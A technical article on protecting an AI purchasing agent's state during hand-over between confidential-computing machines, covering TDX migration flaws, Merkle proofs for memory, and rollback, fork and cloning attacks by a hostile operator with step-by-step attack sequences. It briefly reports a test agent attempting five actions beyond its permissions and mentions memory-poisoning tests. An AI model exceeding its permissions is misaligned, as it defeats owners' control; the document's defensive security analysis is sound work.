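Intel's repair adds a state that marks an import as begun, in which the module rejects commands for building an ordinary guest. Any agent hand-over that can stop halfway needs a similar rule. If the purchasing agent's successor checks the spending limit, pauses for more records and then resumes, no other command should be able to change the limit during the pause. A final check of the complete state before the successor starts work would give further protection.

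Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities. The fixes are in TDX module version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor, and Intel distributed them between September and December 2025. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

The team did not review the migration TD because it "wasn't considered ready", and the 2024 review had covered only the TDX module and the software that loads it. So neither review examined the migration TD, the program that checks the other machine's quote, applies the policy and must never reuse a session key. The flaws they found are weak evidence of whether live migration is less secure than the rest of TDX, since both teams concentrated on new features. But they show that live migration adds a lot of security-critical code, and that serious errors remained after the first review.

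### Current flaws and cloud support

On August 11, 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported further TDX firmware vulnerabilities that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks, access restricted registers or decrypt protected memory. They affected all Google Cloud confidential virtual machines that use TDX. Google had already updated its servers and said most customers did not need to act. It did not say in the notice whether any of these flaws involved migration.

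Live migration makes such flaws matter even on machines the agent has not yet reached. If a policy accepts one outdated host, the operator can move the agent there and exploit a flaw that Intel has already fixed elsewhere. Swidowski and colleagues therefore advise customers to keep reviewing their migration policies and minimum versions even after the repairs.

A cloud may not offer live migration even though the specification is published. In February 2026, the Google team told customers to confirm from the attestation report that their machines had migration support disabled, at least until every machine had received the repair. Google evidently expected that customers could run TDX guests without live migration then. Whatever a provider advertises, the purchasing company can check whether its own agent's machine can be migrated by looking for the migratable mark in the quote.

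### Should an agent be migratable?

The choice depends mostly on whether the owner wants the agent itself to approve each move.

| | Platform moves the whole machine | Agent exports its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks machine B | The migration TD, under conditions set in advance | The predecessor or a helper it has checked |
| Who can start a move | The operator | Whoever the agent's program allows |
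| What arrives | All private memory, including running processes | The parts that the developer selected |
| Change of program version | No | Possible |
| Move from Intel to AMD | No | Possible |
| Work for the agent's developer | Little, unless it uses attached devices | Code to export, import and check the state |

Live migration makes sense for an agent that must not stop, such as one that handles emergency calls, if its owner trusts the operator to keep the whole pool of machines up to date. The purchasing agent can tolerate a pause, and its owner distrusts the operator, which would choose the time and destination of every live migration. The company should therefore reject a migratable guest at launch and have the predecessor check each successor itself.

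## How do Merkle trees prove that inherited memory is authentic?

A successor that has passed the predecessor's checks still has to inherit 1,048,576 records, or about 1 gigabyte. It may need only a few dozen of them to place an order, and the rest can stay on a disk that the operator controls. To check a single hash of the whole collection, however, the successor would have to read every record. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets it check each record separately against one 32-byte hash. This hash, the Merkle root, commits to the whole collection.

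### A tree over eight records

Take eight of the purchasing agent's records, r₁ to r₈, where r₅ is the note that a supplier failed an inspection. H is the hash function SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that mark what follows. The predecessor hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Leaves | h₁ = H(0x00 ‖ r₁), h₂ = H(0x00 ‖ r₂), and so on up to h₈ = H(0x00 ‖ r₈) |
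| Pairs | h₁₋₂ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₋₄ = H(0x01 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₋₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇₋₈ = H(0x01 ‖ h₇ ‖ h₈) |
| Fours | h₁₋₄ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄), h₅₋₈ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈) |
| Root | R = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) |

The successor has R and wants to read record 5. The operator's disk supplies r₅ and three sibling hashes: h₆, h₇₋₈ and h₁₋₄. The successor then works upwards:

1. It computes h₅ = H(0x00 ‖ r₅).
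2. It computes h₅₋₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅ ‖ h₆).
3. It computes h₅₋₈ = H(0x01 ‖ h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈).
4. It computes H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈) and accepts the record only if the result equals R.

If the operator changes "failed" to "passed" in r₅, the first step gives a different hash. The operator would then need false sibling hashes that still lead to R, which would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The record's number determines whether each sibling goes on the left or the right, so the operator can't pass off record 5 as record 6 either.

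Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one of *n* records needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ sibling hashes (the base-2 logarithm, rounded up). For the purchasing agent's 2²⁰ records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Building the tree takes *n* leaf hashes and *n* − 1 others. For this agent, that is about 2.1 million hashes, which occupy 67 megabytes. The operator can store these too, because an incorrect hash only makes a proof fail.

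This construction comes from *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162) by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, which describes an experimental protocol for publicly logging websites' certificates. If the number of records, *n*, is not a power of two, the construction splits the list at the largest power of two below *n*, which gives some records shorter proofs. In a tree of seven records, the last record's proof needs only two hashes.

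### Why do records and pairs have different prefixes?

Without the prefixes, the hash of a pair would be H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and a record consisting of the 64 bytes h₁ ‖ h₂ would have the same hash. A dishonest supplier working with the operator could exploit this by writing a fake payment approval *f* and sending the agent a 64-byte message containing H(*f*) followed by any other hash. The agent stores the message as a record. The operator can later present *f* as a record one level below the message in the tree, with a proof that leads to the genuine root.

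The prefixes prevent this because a record is always hashed with 0x00 in front of it and a pair with 0x01. The predecessor can also state the number of records alongside the root. This fixes the length of every proof, so the successor would reject a proof with an extra level.

Both machines must also turn a record into identical bytes. If machine A stores a record's fields in one order and machine B in another, the hashes differ and the successor rejects a genuine record. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a system that protects agents' memories from planted content, uses an encoding that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers.

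### Showing that a log has only grown

The company may also want to check that the agent has never rewritten its history. Suppose the company saved the agent's root when there were six records. That root was

R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆).

After two more records are added, the root is R. The agent sends the company h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈. The company recomputes R₆ from the first two hashes and R from all three. Both roots depend on the same hashes for records 1 to 6, so the company has confirmed, without seeing those records, that they have not changed.

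Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof and show that it needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For the purchasing agent, that limit is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

A hash chain is a simpler structure in which each new value is the hash of the previous value and the new record. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a "Merkle audit tree" of an agent's steps, but its formula is for a chain. The difference matters when the successor loads only part of the log. To check record 5 of 1,048,576 in a chain, it needs a hash for every later record, about 34 megabytes in total, compared with 640 bytes for a Merkle tree. A chain is adequate if the successor reads the whole log in order anyway. *MutMem* (2026) keeps its chains short by giving each memory its own chain, which holds only the changes to that memory.

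A verifier uses a consistency proof to compare two roots it already has. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different clients, and both versions may correctly extend the same old root. Detecting such forks requires other mechanisms.

### Edited memory and missing records

A log orders records by time, so if a supplier changes its bank account, the log contains the old account number followed by the new one. The operator can show the successor the old record with a valid proof and leave out the new one.

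A sparse Merkle tree places each record according to its name. The predecessor hashes a name such as "supplier 17, bank account" to get a 256-bit number, which determines the record's position among 2²⁵⁶ possible leaves. Almost all of these leaves are empty. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the hash of each one doesn't have to be computed or stored separately. A path to the root has 256 sibling hashes, but with about a million records, only around 20 of them belong to non-empty branches. A proof can list those and use one bit per level to mark the rest as empty, which takes roughly 670 bytes. When the agent edits a record, it replaces the leaf and recomputes the hashes above it, so the old value no longer has a valid proof against the new root.

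The same tree can prove that a record does not exist, using an ordinary path to the root that starts from an empty leaf. Before placing an order, the successor can ask for "supplier 17, failed inspection". If the operator has deleted that note from the disk, the operator can supply neither the note nor a valid proof of absence, so the successor knows that something is wrong. With an ordinary log, the successor would have to read every record to confirm that no such note existed.

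An absence proof covers only one exact name, but many AI agents search their memory by meaning. A separate index compares the question with all the records and returns the closest matches. Forough and colleagues place search services and external storage outside the attested boundary, or only partly inside it. An operator that runs the index can leave out the failed inspection and return ten harmless records, each with a valid proof. The purchasing agent could run the index inside its own TEE. It could also build a smaller tree from all its records about supplier 17 and store the root under that supplier's name. The successor could then load the supplier's complete file before ordering.

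An agent can use a Merkle log for its history and a sparse Merkle tree for its current values. The hand-over must then cover the roots of both.

### Tying the root to the hand-over

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemMark* that labels stored inside a memory snapshot prove little about its origin if an attacker controls the snapshot. The attacker can rewrite the memory and the labels together. The same applies to a Merkle root stored beside the records, because the operator could change a record, rebuild the tree and replace the root.

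The predecessor therefore pauses, computes the final root and makes a hand-over statement with four values:

| Value | What the operator could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Merkle root | Change the records |
| Number of records | Present a proof of the wrong length |
| Version number, raised at each hand-over | Confuse an auditor about which of two genuine states came later |
| Successor's public key | Give the same statement to another instance |

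The predecessor can sign this statement with the agent's signing key, and the successor can verify it with the public key in its own initial data. However, the successor then receives the signing key and could later sign statements in the predecessor's name, which would be a problem for an auditor who has to establish which instance caused a loss. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) similarly points out that if a key is stolen, a date written by the signer does not prove that the signature was made before the theft.

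A quote gives better evidence. The predecessor puts a hash of the statement in the quote's report data, so the quote shows that approved code on machine A produced the statement. The successor cannot forge the quote because it does not control machine A's attestation key.

Existing formats for agents' memories leave some of these values unsigned. *Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) describes an open format for moving memory between agents that use different models. Each entry's identifier is a hash of its contents and of the identifiers of the entries it derives from, and a signature covers a hash of all the entries. The signature does not cover the outer wrapper, which contains the creation date and the name of the source agent. The format also has no version number for the state and no named recipient for the memory as a whole. An operator could put today's date on last month's memory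 and it would still pass verification.

In He and Yu's design, a trusted service signs a receipt for each change, containing hashes of both the old and the new state, so an auditor can follow the receipts from one instance to the next. They note that a receipt shows only that the service saved the new state and does not make the successor active. In 18,000 runs with all the data already in memory, the median time to verify a change was 6.21 milliseconds, but they have not tested a real change of model.

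### Checking records as they load

On machine B, the successor proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the signature or quote on the hand-over statement and confirms that the statement names its own public key.
2. It keeps the root and the number of records in protected memory.
3. When it needs a record, it copies the record and its proof from the disk into protected memory.
4. It checks this copy against the root and uses only this copy. If it went back to the disk after checking, the operator could have swapped the record in the meantime.
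5. If the check fails, it rejects the record and asks for a backup.
6. When it edits a record, it recomputes the leaf and the 20 hashes above it, and replaces the root in protected memory.

The successor can shorten the proofs by keeping part of the tree in protected memory. Storing the 1,024 hashes ten levels below the root takes only 32 kilobytes and reduces each proof from 20 hashes to 10.

The tree also helps when the predecessor sends most of the records in advance and the recently changed ones after it has paused. The predecessor computes the root only after pausing, so the root covers the final version of every record. The successor combines the two batches and computes its own root, which will differ if it still has one outdated record. The two sides can find that record by comparing hashes from the top of the tree down, following the mismatch at each level. After 20 steps they know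 which record to send again, without resending the rest of the gigabyte.

### When is a tree worth having?

A successor that receives its whole state at once and loads it before starting work gains almost nothing from checking a Merkle tree, because authenticated encryption (encryption with an authentication code, as in TDX and TALOS) already protects that state.

A plain list of hashes is enough for a small number of files. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes moving a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, checking 76 files on the way out and 77 on the return against a list of versions and hashes. Such a list is about 2.5 kilobytes and has the main advantage of a tree, which is that the recipient can check any file separately. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent list would be 34 megabytes.

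A Merkle tree is useful when the agent loads a few records at a time from storage it does not trust. If each record were only encrypted separately, the operator could return last month's encrypted copy of one record, and its authentication code would still be valid. With a tree, the successor can detect the substitution because the root covers the current version. If an order requires 200 records, the successor reads about 330 kilobytes, including proofs, instead of 1 gigabyte.

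A signed root also helps outside auditors. Only someone with the secret key can check an authentication code, and anyone with that key could have made the code. With a signed root, the company can show a tax inspector one payment and 20 hashes without revealing the other records. Ravindran's format is less private, because anyone who exports one fact must include all the entries from which it derives. The original signature also covers the complete collection, so it does not match a partial export. *Infrastructure for Valuable, Tradable, and Verifiable Agent Memory* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which owners sell their agents' memories to outsiders, with evidence of how the agents produced them.

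The tree is perhaps most valuable for an agent that has been handed over many times. Unlike a TDX guest's launch measurement, the early records in a Merkle log do not depend on every later machine being uncompromised. A compromised third machine can add false records, but it cannot change earlier ones without failing a consistency proof, as long as an outside party has kept the earlier root.

A tree is less convenient if parts of the log may be lost. Zhang, Mao and colleagues therefore close a separate tree at the end of each session and store each record's proof inside the record itself. A surviving record can then be checked against the signed root even if the rest of the log is gone. The method only works for finished trees, because adding records later would change the proofs. It would add as much as 640 bytes to each of the purchasing agent's 1-kilobyte records.

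### Costs in existing agent memory systems

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle log of everything an agent does on its owner's computer. Its proofs grew from 128 bytes for 10 entries to 448 bytes for 10,000, as the formula predicts. The time to produce a proof grew much faster, from 30 microseconds to 19 milliseconds, because the software loads every stored hash before it picks out the 14 it needs. At that rate, a proof for the purchasing agent would take about 2 seconds.

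MemLineage seems to have the same problem. It took 16.4 microseconds to produce a proof from a tree of 16 entries and 298.7 microseconds from a tree of 256. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the extra levels in the tree, but the levels only doubled, from 4 to 8, while the time rose 18-fold. Their code probably recomputes much of the tree for each proof. In both systems, better software could directly look up the few hashes each proof needs.

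Merkle proofs are quick to check. Every time the agent retrieves an entry, MemLineage verifies the entry's signature and Merkle proof. Both checks together took 82 microseconds, almost all of it for the signature, while a Merkle proof in a log of 64 entries took 3.2 microseconds. The successor could save most of this time by verifying one signature on the root and none on individual records. Signatures on each record are still useful if several people or programs write to the memory, because they show who wrote each record. But they do not reveal deletions, because the signatures on the remaining records stay valid.

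*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reduces the cost of writing by building a tree once every 100 events.

| System | What it protects | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| PunkGo | Log of an agent's actions | Up to 1.3 ms per action; about 400 actions per second |
| MemLineage | Signed memory entries | 214 µs to write an entry; 82 µs to verify one |
| Portable Agent Memory | Exported memory | 4.1 ms to verify the hashes of 127 entries |
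| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Log of tool calls | About 48 µs and 512 bytes per event; about 4.1 ms for every 100th event |

These delays are tiny compared with the time a language model takes to answer. Storage may matter more, since a million events at 512 bytes each would take up about half a gigabyte. If Portable Agent Memory's verification time scaled linearly, checking the purchasing agent's memory would take about 34 seconds, which is acceptable once per hand-over.

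Ravindran also reports that the format detected all 1,000 single-field changes in a test. Any correct use of a secure hash function would detect them, so the result mainly shows that the software has no obvious bug. An attacker could change a field and recompute the hashes, and then only the signature would reveal the change.

PunkGo and MemLineage both depend on the host being honest. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could edit the stored log and rebuild the tree, and leaves TEEs and outside copies of the root to future work. Ouyang and Hou treat keys held in a TEE as an optional extension and did not test them. Either system would therefore have to run inside the TEE on machine B, and nobody has measured its speed there.

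### What a valid proof leaves open

A week-old root and the records that match it will pass every check above. The version number helps only if the successor can reliably learn the latest number.

An authentic record can also be false. Ouyang and Hou tested signatures and Merkle proofs, without their other defences, against three ways of poisoning an agent's memory. The signatures and proofs stopped only one of them. In the other two, the agent itself had saved the harmful content, so the signature on it was genuine.

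Some events never reach the log. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded its permissions. PunkGo blocked those five and logged only the remaining 15, so an auditor with a complete set of valid proofs would not learn of the blocked attempts. PunkGo also accepts an agent's own report of what a command produced and does not check that the files mentioned in the report exist.

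One remedy is to record actions as they happen. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a trusted layer that sits between an agent's proposed actions and their execution and keeps a hash-chained ledger of the safety-critical actions that ran. If the agent's memory lists a safety check as done, the layer looks for that check in the ledger. The purchasing agent's program could also add each order to the tree before signing it, so that no signed order could be missing from the log. The log would still lack any approval that a manager gave by phone and nobody entered.

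Even a complete set of true records does not determine what the model reads. *Memory Projection Records* (2026), an Internet-Draft, notes that verifying a stored memory does not show which memories a program selected for a particular request, or in what order and form the model received them. It proposes a separate signed record of that selection. In the purchasing agent's case, this record could show whether the model had received the failed inspection when it chose the supplier.

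### Deleting a record

A former employee may ask the company to erase the approvals she gave. The successor can delete the text of each approval and keep its leaf hash. The root stays the same and all the other proofs still work, but anyone who guesses the deleted text can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the leaf hash. If an approval consists of one of 200 names, a date within the year and a whole-dollar amount up to $10,000, there are 730 million possibilities, and a graphics card can try them all in seconds.

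Proofs for other records leak in the same way. An auditor who receives a proof for record 5 also receives h₆ and can use it to test guesses about record 6. The agent can prevent both leaks by adding 32 random bytes to every record before hashing it and deleting those bytes when it deletes the text, because nobody can test a guess without them.

Zhang suggests encrypting the entries about each person with a separate key and building the tree over the encrypted text. The company can then erase a person's entries by destroying their key, which leaves the tree intact. PunkGo does not do this yet. Zhang adds that legal duties to keep logs, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may override a request for erasure.

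The successor must distinguish an approved deletion from a gap that the operator made. In MemLineage, deleting an entry adds a tombstone, a marker that records which entry was deleted and why, while the original leaf stays in the log. He and Yu likewise accept a missing event only if an authorised tombstone replaces it. A tombstone still reveals that an entry existed, and a reason such as "employee's request" may reveal more.

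Ravindran's format replaces an erased entry's content with a placeholder, and Ravindran says authorised parties can recover the original. If they can, the data still exist, so the format does not seem to meet a legal duty to erase them. Using a placeholder also conflicts with the format's published verification procedure, which recomputes every entry's identifier from its content and makes no exception for erased entries.

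Agents often hold several copies of the same information. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) stores each remembered fact in a keyword index, a time-ordered store and an index for searching by meaning. Each has its own procedures for erasing the fact and confirming that it is gone. The purchasing agent's successor would have to do the same for any index it inherits or rebuilds, and for summaries that mention the employee.

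An absence proof can show that the successor's current memory no longer contains a record, but it cannot rule out that the operator kept an old copy of the disk. If the records on that copy are encrypted, nobody can read them once every copy of the key is gone. So the predecessor must erase its own keys when it shuts down, and the company must check that no backup still holds them.

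## How can old copies and second copies be kept from passing as the successor?

A Merkle root fixes one exact version of the agent's memory, but the operator can still choose which version the successor gets. Suppose that on Monday the purchasing agent has $40,000 of its monthly budget left, and the operator copies its encrypted disk. By Friday the agent has spent the money. The operator cuts the power and restarts the agent from Monday's disk. All the usual checks succeed:

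- The storage key has not changed since Monday, so the data decrypt and their authentication codes match.
- The agent's signature on Monday's Merkle root is genuine.
- Every record has a valid proof against that root.
- The program is the approved one, so its measurement equals the reference value.

An agent restarted from an old copy finds $40,000 in its budget and spends it again. An operator working with a dishonest supplier could repeat this every week. In a fork, two copies run at once and spend the same budget twice without any restart.

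A rollback can reset other limits. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password manager that limits the number of wrong guesses. An attacker who can reset its state can keep guessing.

The nonces in the attestation handshake show that the predecessor is presenting its state now, but not that the state is current. The operator may have restarted the predecessor from an old copy of its disk an hour before the move. *Chimera* (2026) calls the missing guarantee state continuity, meaning that a program resumes in the state it was in when it was interrupted. Neither enclaves nor confidential virtual machines provide it.

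### Numbering the saved states

To recognise an old state, the agent needs a small piece of information that the operator cannot roll back. SGX originally gave each enclave up to 256 monotonic counters for this. Before saving its state, the agent raises its counter, say from 7 to 8, and includes the 8 in the sealed data. After a restart, it compares the number in the data with the counter. If the operator supplies an older state numbered 3, the agent refuses it because the counter is at 8.

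A crash between raising the counter and saving the state causes a problem whichever comes first. If the agent raises the counter first and then crashes, no saved state is numbered 8, so the agent cannot resume. If it saves first, the operator can crash it several times before the counter rises and collect several different states numbered 8, all of which will pass once the counter reaches 8.

A register outside the operator's control can avoid both problems by storing the latest Merkle root instead of a number. The agent saves its new state, registers the new root, and only then deletes the old state and sends the order. No matter when the agent crashes, exactly one saved version of its state matches the register.

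### Moving an enclave without its counters

SGX counters are tied to one machine. Alder and colleagues described what an attacker could do if a program moved to another machine without its counters. Their examples were Teechan and a trusted counter service called TrInX, but the attacks apply to any agent that relies on such counters.

To fork the purchasing agent, the operator would do the following:

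1. Start the agent on machine A and tell it to shut down. The agent creates a counter, raises it to 1 and saves its state with the number 1.
2. Restart the agent from that state and move it to machine B, where it carries on with a new counter.
3. End the old process on machine A and start it again from the saved state. A's counter is still 1, so the agent accepts the state.

Two agents are now running. In the design by Gu and colleagues, the source sets a flag that keeps it from working after a move, but they do not say whether the flag is saved to disk. If it is only in memory, the restart in step 3 clears it. If it is on disk, the agent can never move back to machine A, because a legitimate return looks the same as a fork.

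The rollback attack assumes that the agent can decrypt its saved state on both machines, for example with a key from a key service:

1. The operator again obtains a state numbered 1 on machine A.
2. The agent continues on A and saves states 2, 3, 4 and so on.
3. The operator moves the running agent to machine B and tells it to shut down. The agent has no counter on B, so it creates one and raises it to 1.
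4. The operator restarts the agent on B with the first state from A. Both numbers are 1, and the agent accepts it.

To prevent both attacks, Alder and colleagues combine the helper enclaves described earlier, which they call migration enclaves, with a migration library inside each program. The library encrypts the program's data with a portable sealing key instead of the chip's own key, then seals the portable key to the current chip. After a move, only that key needs re-encrypting, which for the purchasing agent is 16 bytes instead of a gigabyte.

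A move then works like this:

1. The library stops the program's work and deletes its counters on machine A. It continues only when SGX confirms the deletion.
2. It sends the counter values and the portable key to A's migration enclave.
3. The migration enclaves on A and B attest each other and check that both belong to the same cloud provider.
4. B's migration enclave gives the data to a program with exactly the same measurement as the source.
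5. The library on B creates new counters and treats the old values as offsets. If a counter stood at 58 on A, the new one starts at 0 with an offset of 58, and the program sees 58.
6. B confirms the transfer, and A's migration enclave deletes its copy of the data.

The offset saves time, because SGX limits how fast a program may raise a counter. Deleting the counters stops the fork, because every old state on machine A refers to a counter that no longer exists, and SGX does not let anyone create it again with a lower value. The agent can still return to A with new counters.

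Across 1,000 migrations, the procedure added an average of 0.47 seconds to the time to move the virtual machine. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer than with SGX's own function, and reading one took about the same time. The two components total 1,157 lines of code, few enough for a careful audit.

Because machine A deletes the counters before sending the data, a crash between the two steps makes the agent's saved states on A useless and may leave it with nothing to restart from. A lost confirmation is a greater worry. Alder and colleagues say that the migration enclave sends the data to only one destination, but also that it keeps the data after an error so that someone can choose another. They do not explain how the enclave would distinguish a failed transfer from a successful one whose confirmation the operator blocked. If the transfer had succeeded, sending the data to a machine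 C would create a fork. In their comparison, Wilde and colleagues find that the design provides state continuity but not atomicity, which they define as leaving exactly one of the two copies active.

### Do current servers still have these counters?

Alder and colleagues' design needs a different source of counters before anyone can use it in a modern data centre. According to Intel, enclaves on server hardware have no access to the service that provided counters and trusted time. Intel explained on its forum that the counters depended on a management engine that almost no server contains. Intel removed the service from all Linux systems with version 2.9 of its development kit, though in 2021 it still listed the counters as supported on Windows 10. In January 2026, Briongos and colleagues still described hardware counters as unavailable to SGX programs in the cloud. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono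 and colleagues, 2026) points out that confidential virtual machines have no local equivalent either.

The old counters were also slow and fragile. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that incrementing one took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory storing it wore out after about 1.05 million writes, or about three days at one write every 250 milliseconds. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the machine deleted every counter.

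Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* reports that some cloud providers replace these APIs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. But Intel's instructions route the enclave's request through the untrusted part of the application, and according to Intel's forum reply, SGX never had a secure path to a TPM. The operator could answer in the TPM's place with an old counter value, unless the TPM signs its answer together with a fresh nonce from the enclave.

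Keyfort puts software counters into the protected firmware of small devices and can keep them in storage that resists replay. The counters added less than 2% to the time needed to read or write the state. Cloud customers cannot add such firmware to a rented server.

### Counters on other machines

In ROTE, enclaves on a group of machines store counters for one another, so the agent does not have to trust a single machine to store its counter. When the agent saves a new state, it sends the new counter value to the group and waits for enough confirmations. After a restart, it retrieves the stored values from the group and uses the highest one.

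The size of the group depends on how many failures it must survive:

n = f + 2u + 1

Here *f* is the number of machines an attacker has compromised and *u* is the number that may be unreachable at any time. The agent waits for answers from n − u of the n machines. With f = 1 and u = 1, the group needs four machines and the agent waits for three answers. Any two sets of three machines share at least two. At most one of those shared machines is compromised, so at least one uncompromised machine that took part in the latest update also answers the next query.

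An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds in a group spread over distant locations. Even the longer delay would hardly matter to an agent that places a few orders an hour.

Matetic and colleagues state that the only way to violate integrity is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. An operator that runs every machine in the group could try this, so the purchasing company would want some of them to belong to someone else. The group must also be set up honestly. Otherwise, the operator could create two groups and have each copy of the agent consult a different one. Briongos and Soriente note in *No Forking Way* (2023) that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, while a similar system, NARRATOR, uses a blockchain.

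Nimble, a later service for cloud programs, keeps a ledger to which customers can only add entries. The ledger can be kept on untrusted storage because small protected programs on several machines keep track of its latest entry. A majority of these programs must confirm each new entry. The agent can store its current Merkle root in the ledger.

A blockchain or another consensus ledger spreads the job among more parties. Of the 72 SGX applications that Briongos and colleagues examined, 11 used a trusted third party against forks, and nine of those relied on a decentralised ledger. The agent must trust that enough participants are honest. It must also make sure that it sees the newest entries, because the operator controls its network connection and can withhold them. Signed answers to a fresh nonce from enough participants would solve this. If the participants run the ledger inside TEEs, they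 face the rollback problem themselves. *Chimera* deals with attackers who restart members of a consensus group from old states.

| Where the latest number or root is kept | What the company must trust |
|---|---|
| ROTE's group of enclaves | That nobody resets the whole group, and whoever set it up |
| Nimble | A majority of its protected programs |
| Blockchain or consensus ledger | Enough of the participants, and a connection that shows the newest entries |
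| The company's own server | Its own staff and backups |

The purchasing company owns its agent, so it can run its own small server to store one 32-byte root. Briongos and colleagues object that trusted third parties are hard to find in practice, which is a fair point about software for the general public, but the company doesn't need a third party. It must be careful with backups, because restoring the server from last week's copy would make last week's agent look current.

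Checking with an outside service before every save slows an agent down. According to Sommer and colleagues, existing services take 1 to 76 milliseconds per update. Their own storage system, CVM-Store, can group writes and confirm them together, at intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds. After a crash, the operator can roll the store back only as far as the last confirmed group. The purchasing agent could save ordinary notes in groups, but it should wait for confirmation before it sends an order. *Rollbaccine* (2025) instead replicates a confidential virtual machine's disk on other machines.

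Sometimes the owner wants an old state back, for example after a faulty update has corrupted the agent's memory. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier defences for treating every rollback as an attack. The paper's system, Rebound, allows rollbacks that a policy authorises and blocks the rest. With a simple register, the company could get a similar result by approving the contents of state 40 as a new state 43. The agent would still have to ask the bank which payments it had made since state 40, because restoring its memory does not reverse them.

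### Clones on one machine

A counter that detects old states can still miss a second copy. SGX prevents anyone from copying a running enclave's memory into another enclave, but it does not limit how many enclaves the operator starts from the same program. These enclaves all have the same measurement and can unseal the same data. Suppose the counter is at 8 and the operator starts two copies of the purchasing agent from state 8. Both pass the check, and the operator then sends the factory's requests to one copy and the offices' requests to the other.

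Relying mostly on published designs and code, Briongos and colleagues found 14 of the 72 applications open to such cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and were safe from rollbacks. Seven saved no state, so they had nothing to roll back, but an attacker could still divide their users between two copies. The 72 applications came from two public collections, so the share of about 20% may not hold for SGX software in general. One blockchain system, Proof of Luck, avoided cloning by reserving every counter on the machine, which left none for other software.

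Checking the counter before each action, not just at start-up, would help. Suppose each copy raises the counter before it places an order. The first copy gets the expected 9, but the second gets 10 and stops, because something else has used the counter. The first copy then gets 11 instead of 10 on its next order, so it stops too. A register that accepts a new root only from a caller that names the current one lets the first copy continue and rejects the second.

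CloneBuster, the system that Briongos and Soriente describe, needs no outside party. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the chip share:

1. Each enclave chooses a group of places in the cache. Enclaves with the same program choose the same group.
2. The enclave fills those places with its own data and repeatedly measures how long it takes to read them.
3. If a clone is running, the two keep pushing each other's data out of the cache, and the reads become slower in a recognisable pattern.
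4. A classifier decides from the pattern whether a clone is present.

The clone detector works even if the operating system is malicious. It reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms. It added about 800 lines of trusted code and slowed the protected programs by at most 4%.

CloneBuster detects clones only on its own machine, though. During a hand-over, the most likely duplicate is the predecessor on machine A, which shares no cache with the successor on B. CloneBuster would also miss an older version of the agent's program, because it would use different places in the cache. The instance limits in TALOS's registry and in Keyfort likewise apply to one machine. CloneBuster is best used as an addition to counters on a single SGX server, and its designers recommend using the two together.

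### The crash dilemma

A register can establish which state is the latest, but the two machines must also agree on when the right to act passes to the successor. As with the designs for single enclaves, a lost message can leave no agent running if the predecessor stops before the successor starts, or two running if the predecessor waits for the successor's confirmation.

More confirmations do not solve this. If a protocol settles the matter with five messages, the sender of the fifth cannot know whether it arrived, so the sender must act the same way whether or not the message arrived. The protocol therefore has to be safe without the fifth message. The same reasoning applies to the fourth message, and so on until no messages are left.

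A designer can still choose which failure to risk. For the purchasing agent, a day without orders is a nuisance, but a fork could cost $40,000 or more, so the predecessor should stop before the successor starts. For an agent that watches a patient's heart monitor, running two copies for a minute might be better than running none. In both cases, the time in doubt should be short, and there are three common ways to limit the damage.

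In a **two-phase hand-over**, the machines prepare the move in a phase that either side can cancel, and then commit to it. In Keyfort, if a time limit runs out during preparation, the source resumes and the destination's firmware destroys its copy. The encryption key is specific to the session, so nobody can later use the state exported in a cancelled attempt. After the commit, the source is permanently gone, and its machine can resend the start message a few times before raising an alarm. TDX's start token similarly marks the point after which the source must not resume on its own. Keyfort's firmware has to keep its record of the move in storage that resists rollback. Otherwise, the operator could restore a record from before the commit, which could leave both copies running or neither.

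A **lease** is a permission to act that expires unless its holder renews it. For example, the company's server might grant the predecessor ten minutes at a time. If machine A goes silent, the server waits until the last lease has run out and then grants one to the successor, without needing a message from A. The predecessor counts its ten minutes from when it sent the request, and the server counts from when it granted the lease, which is later. The predecessor therefore stops first, as long as both clocks run at the same speed. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases supported by TEEs to control how many instances of a program may run.

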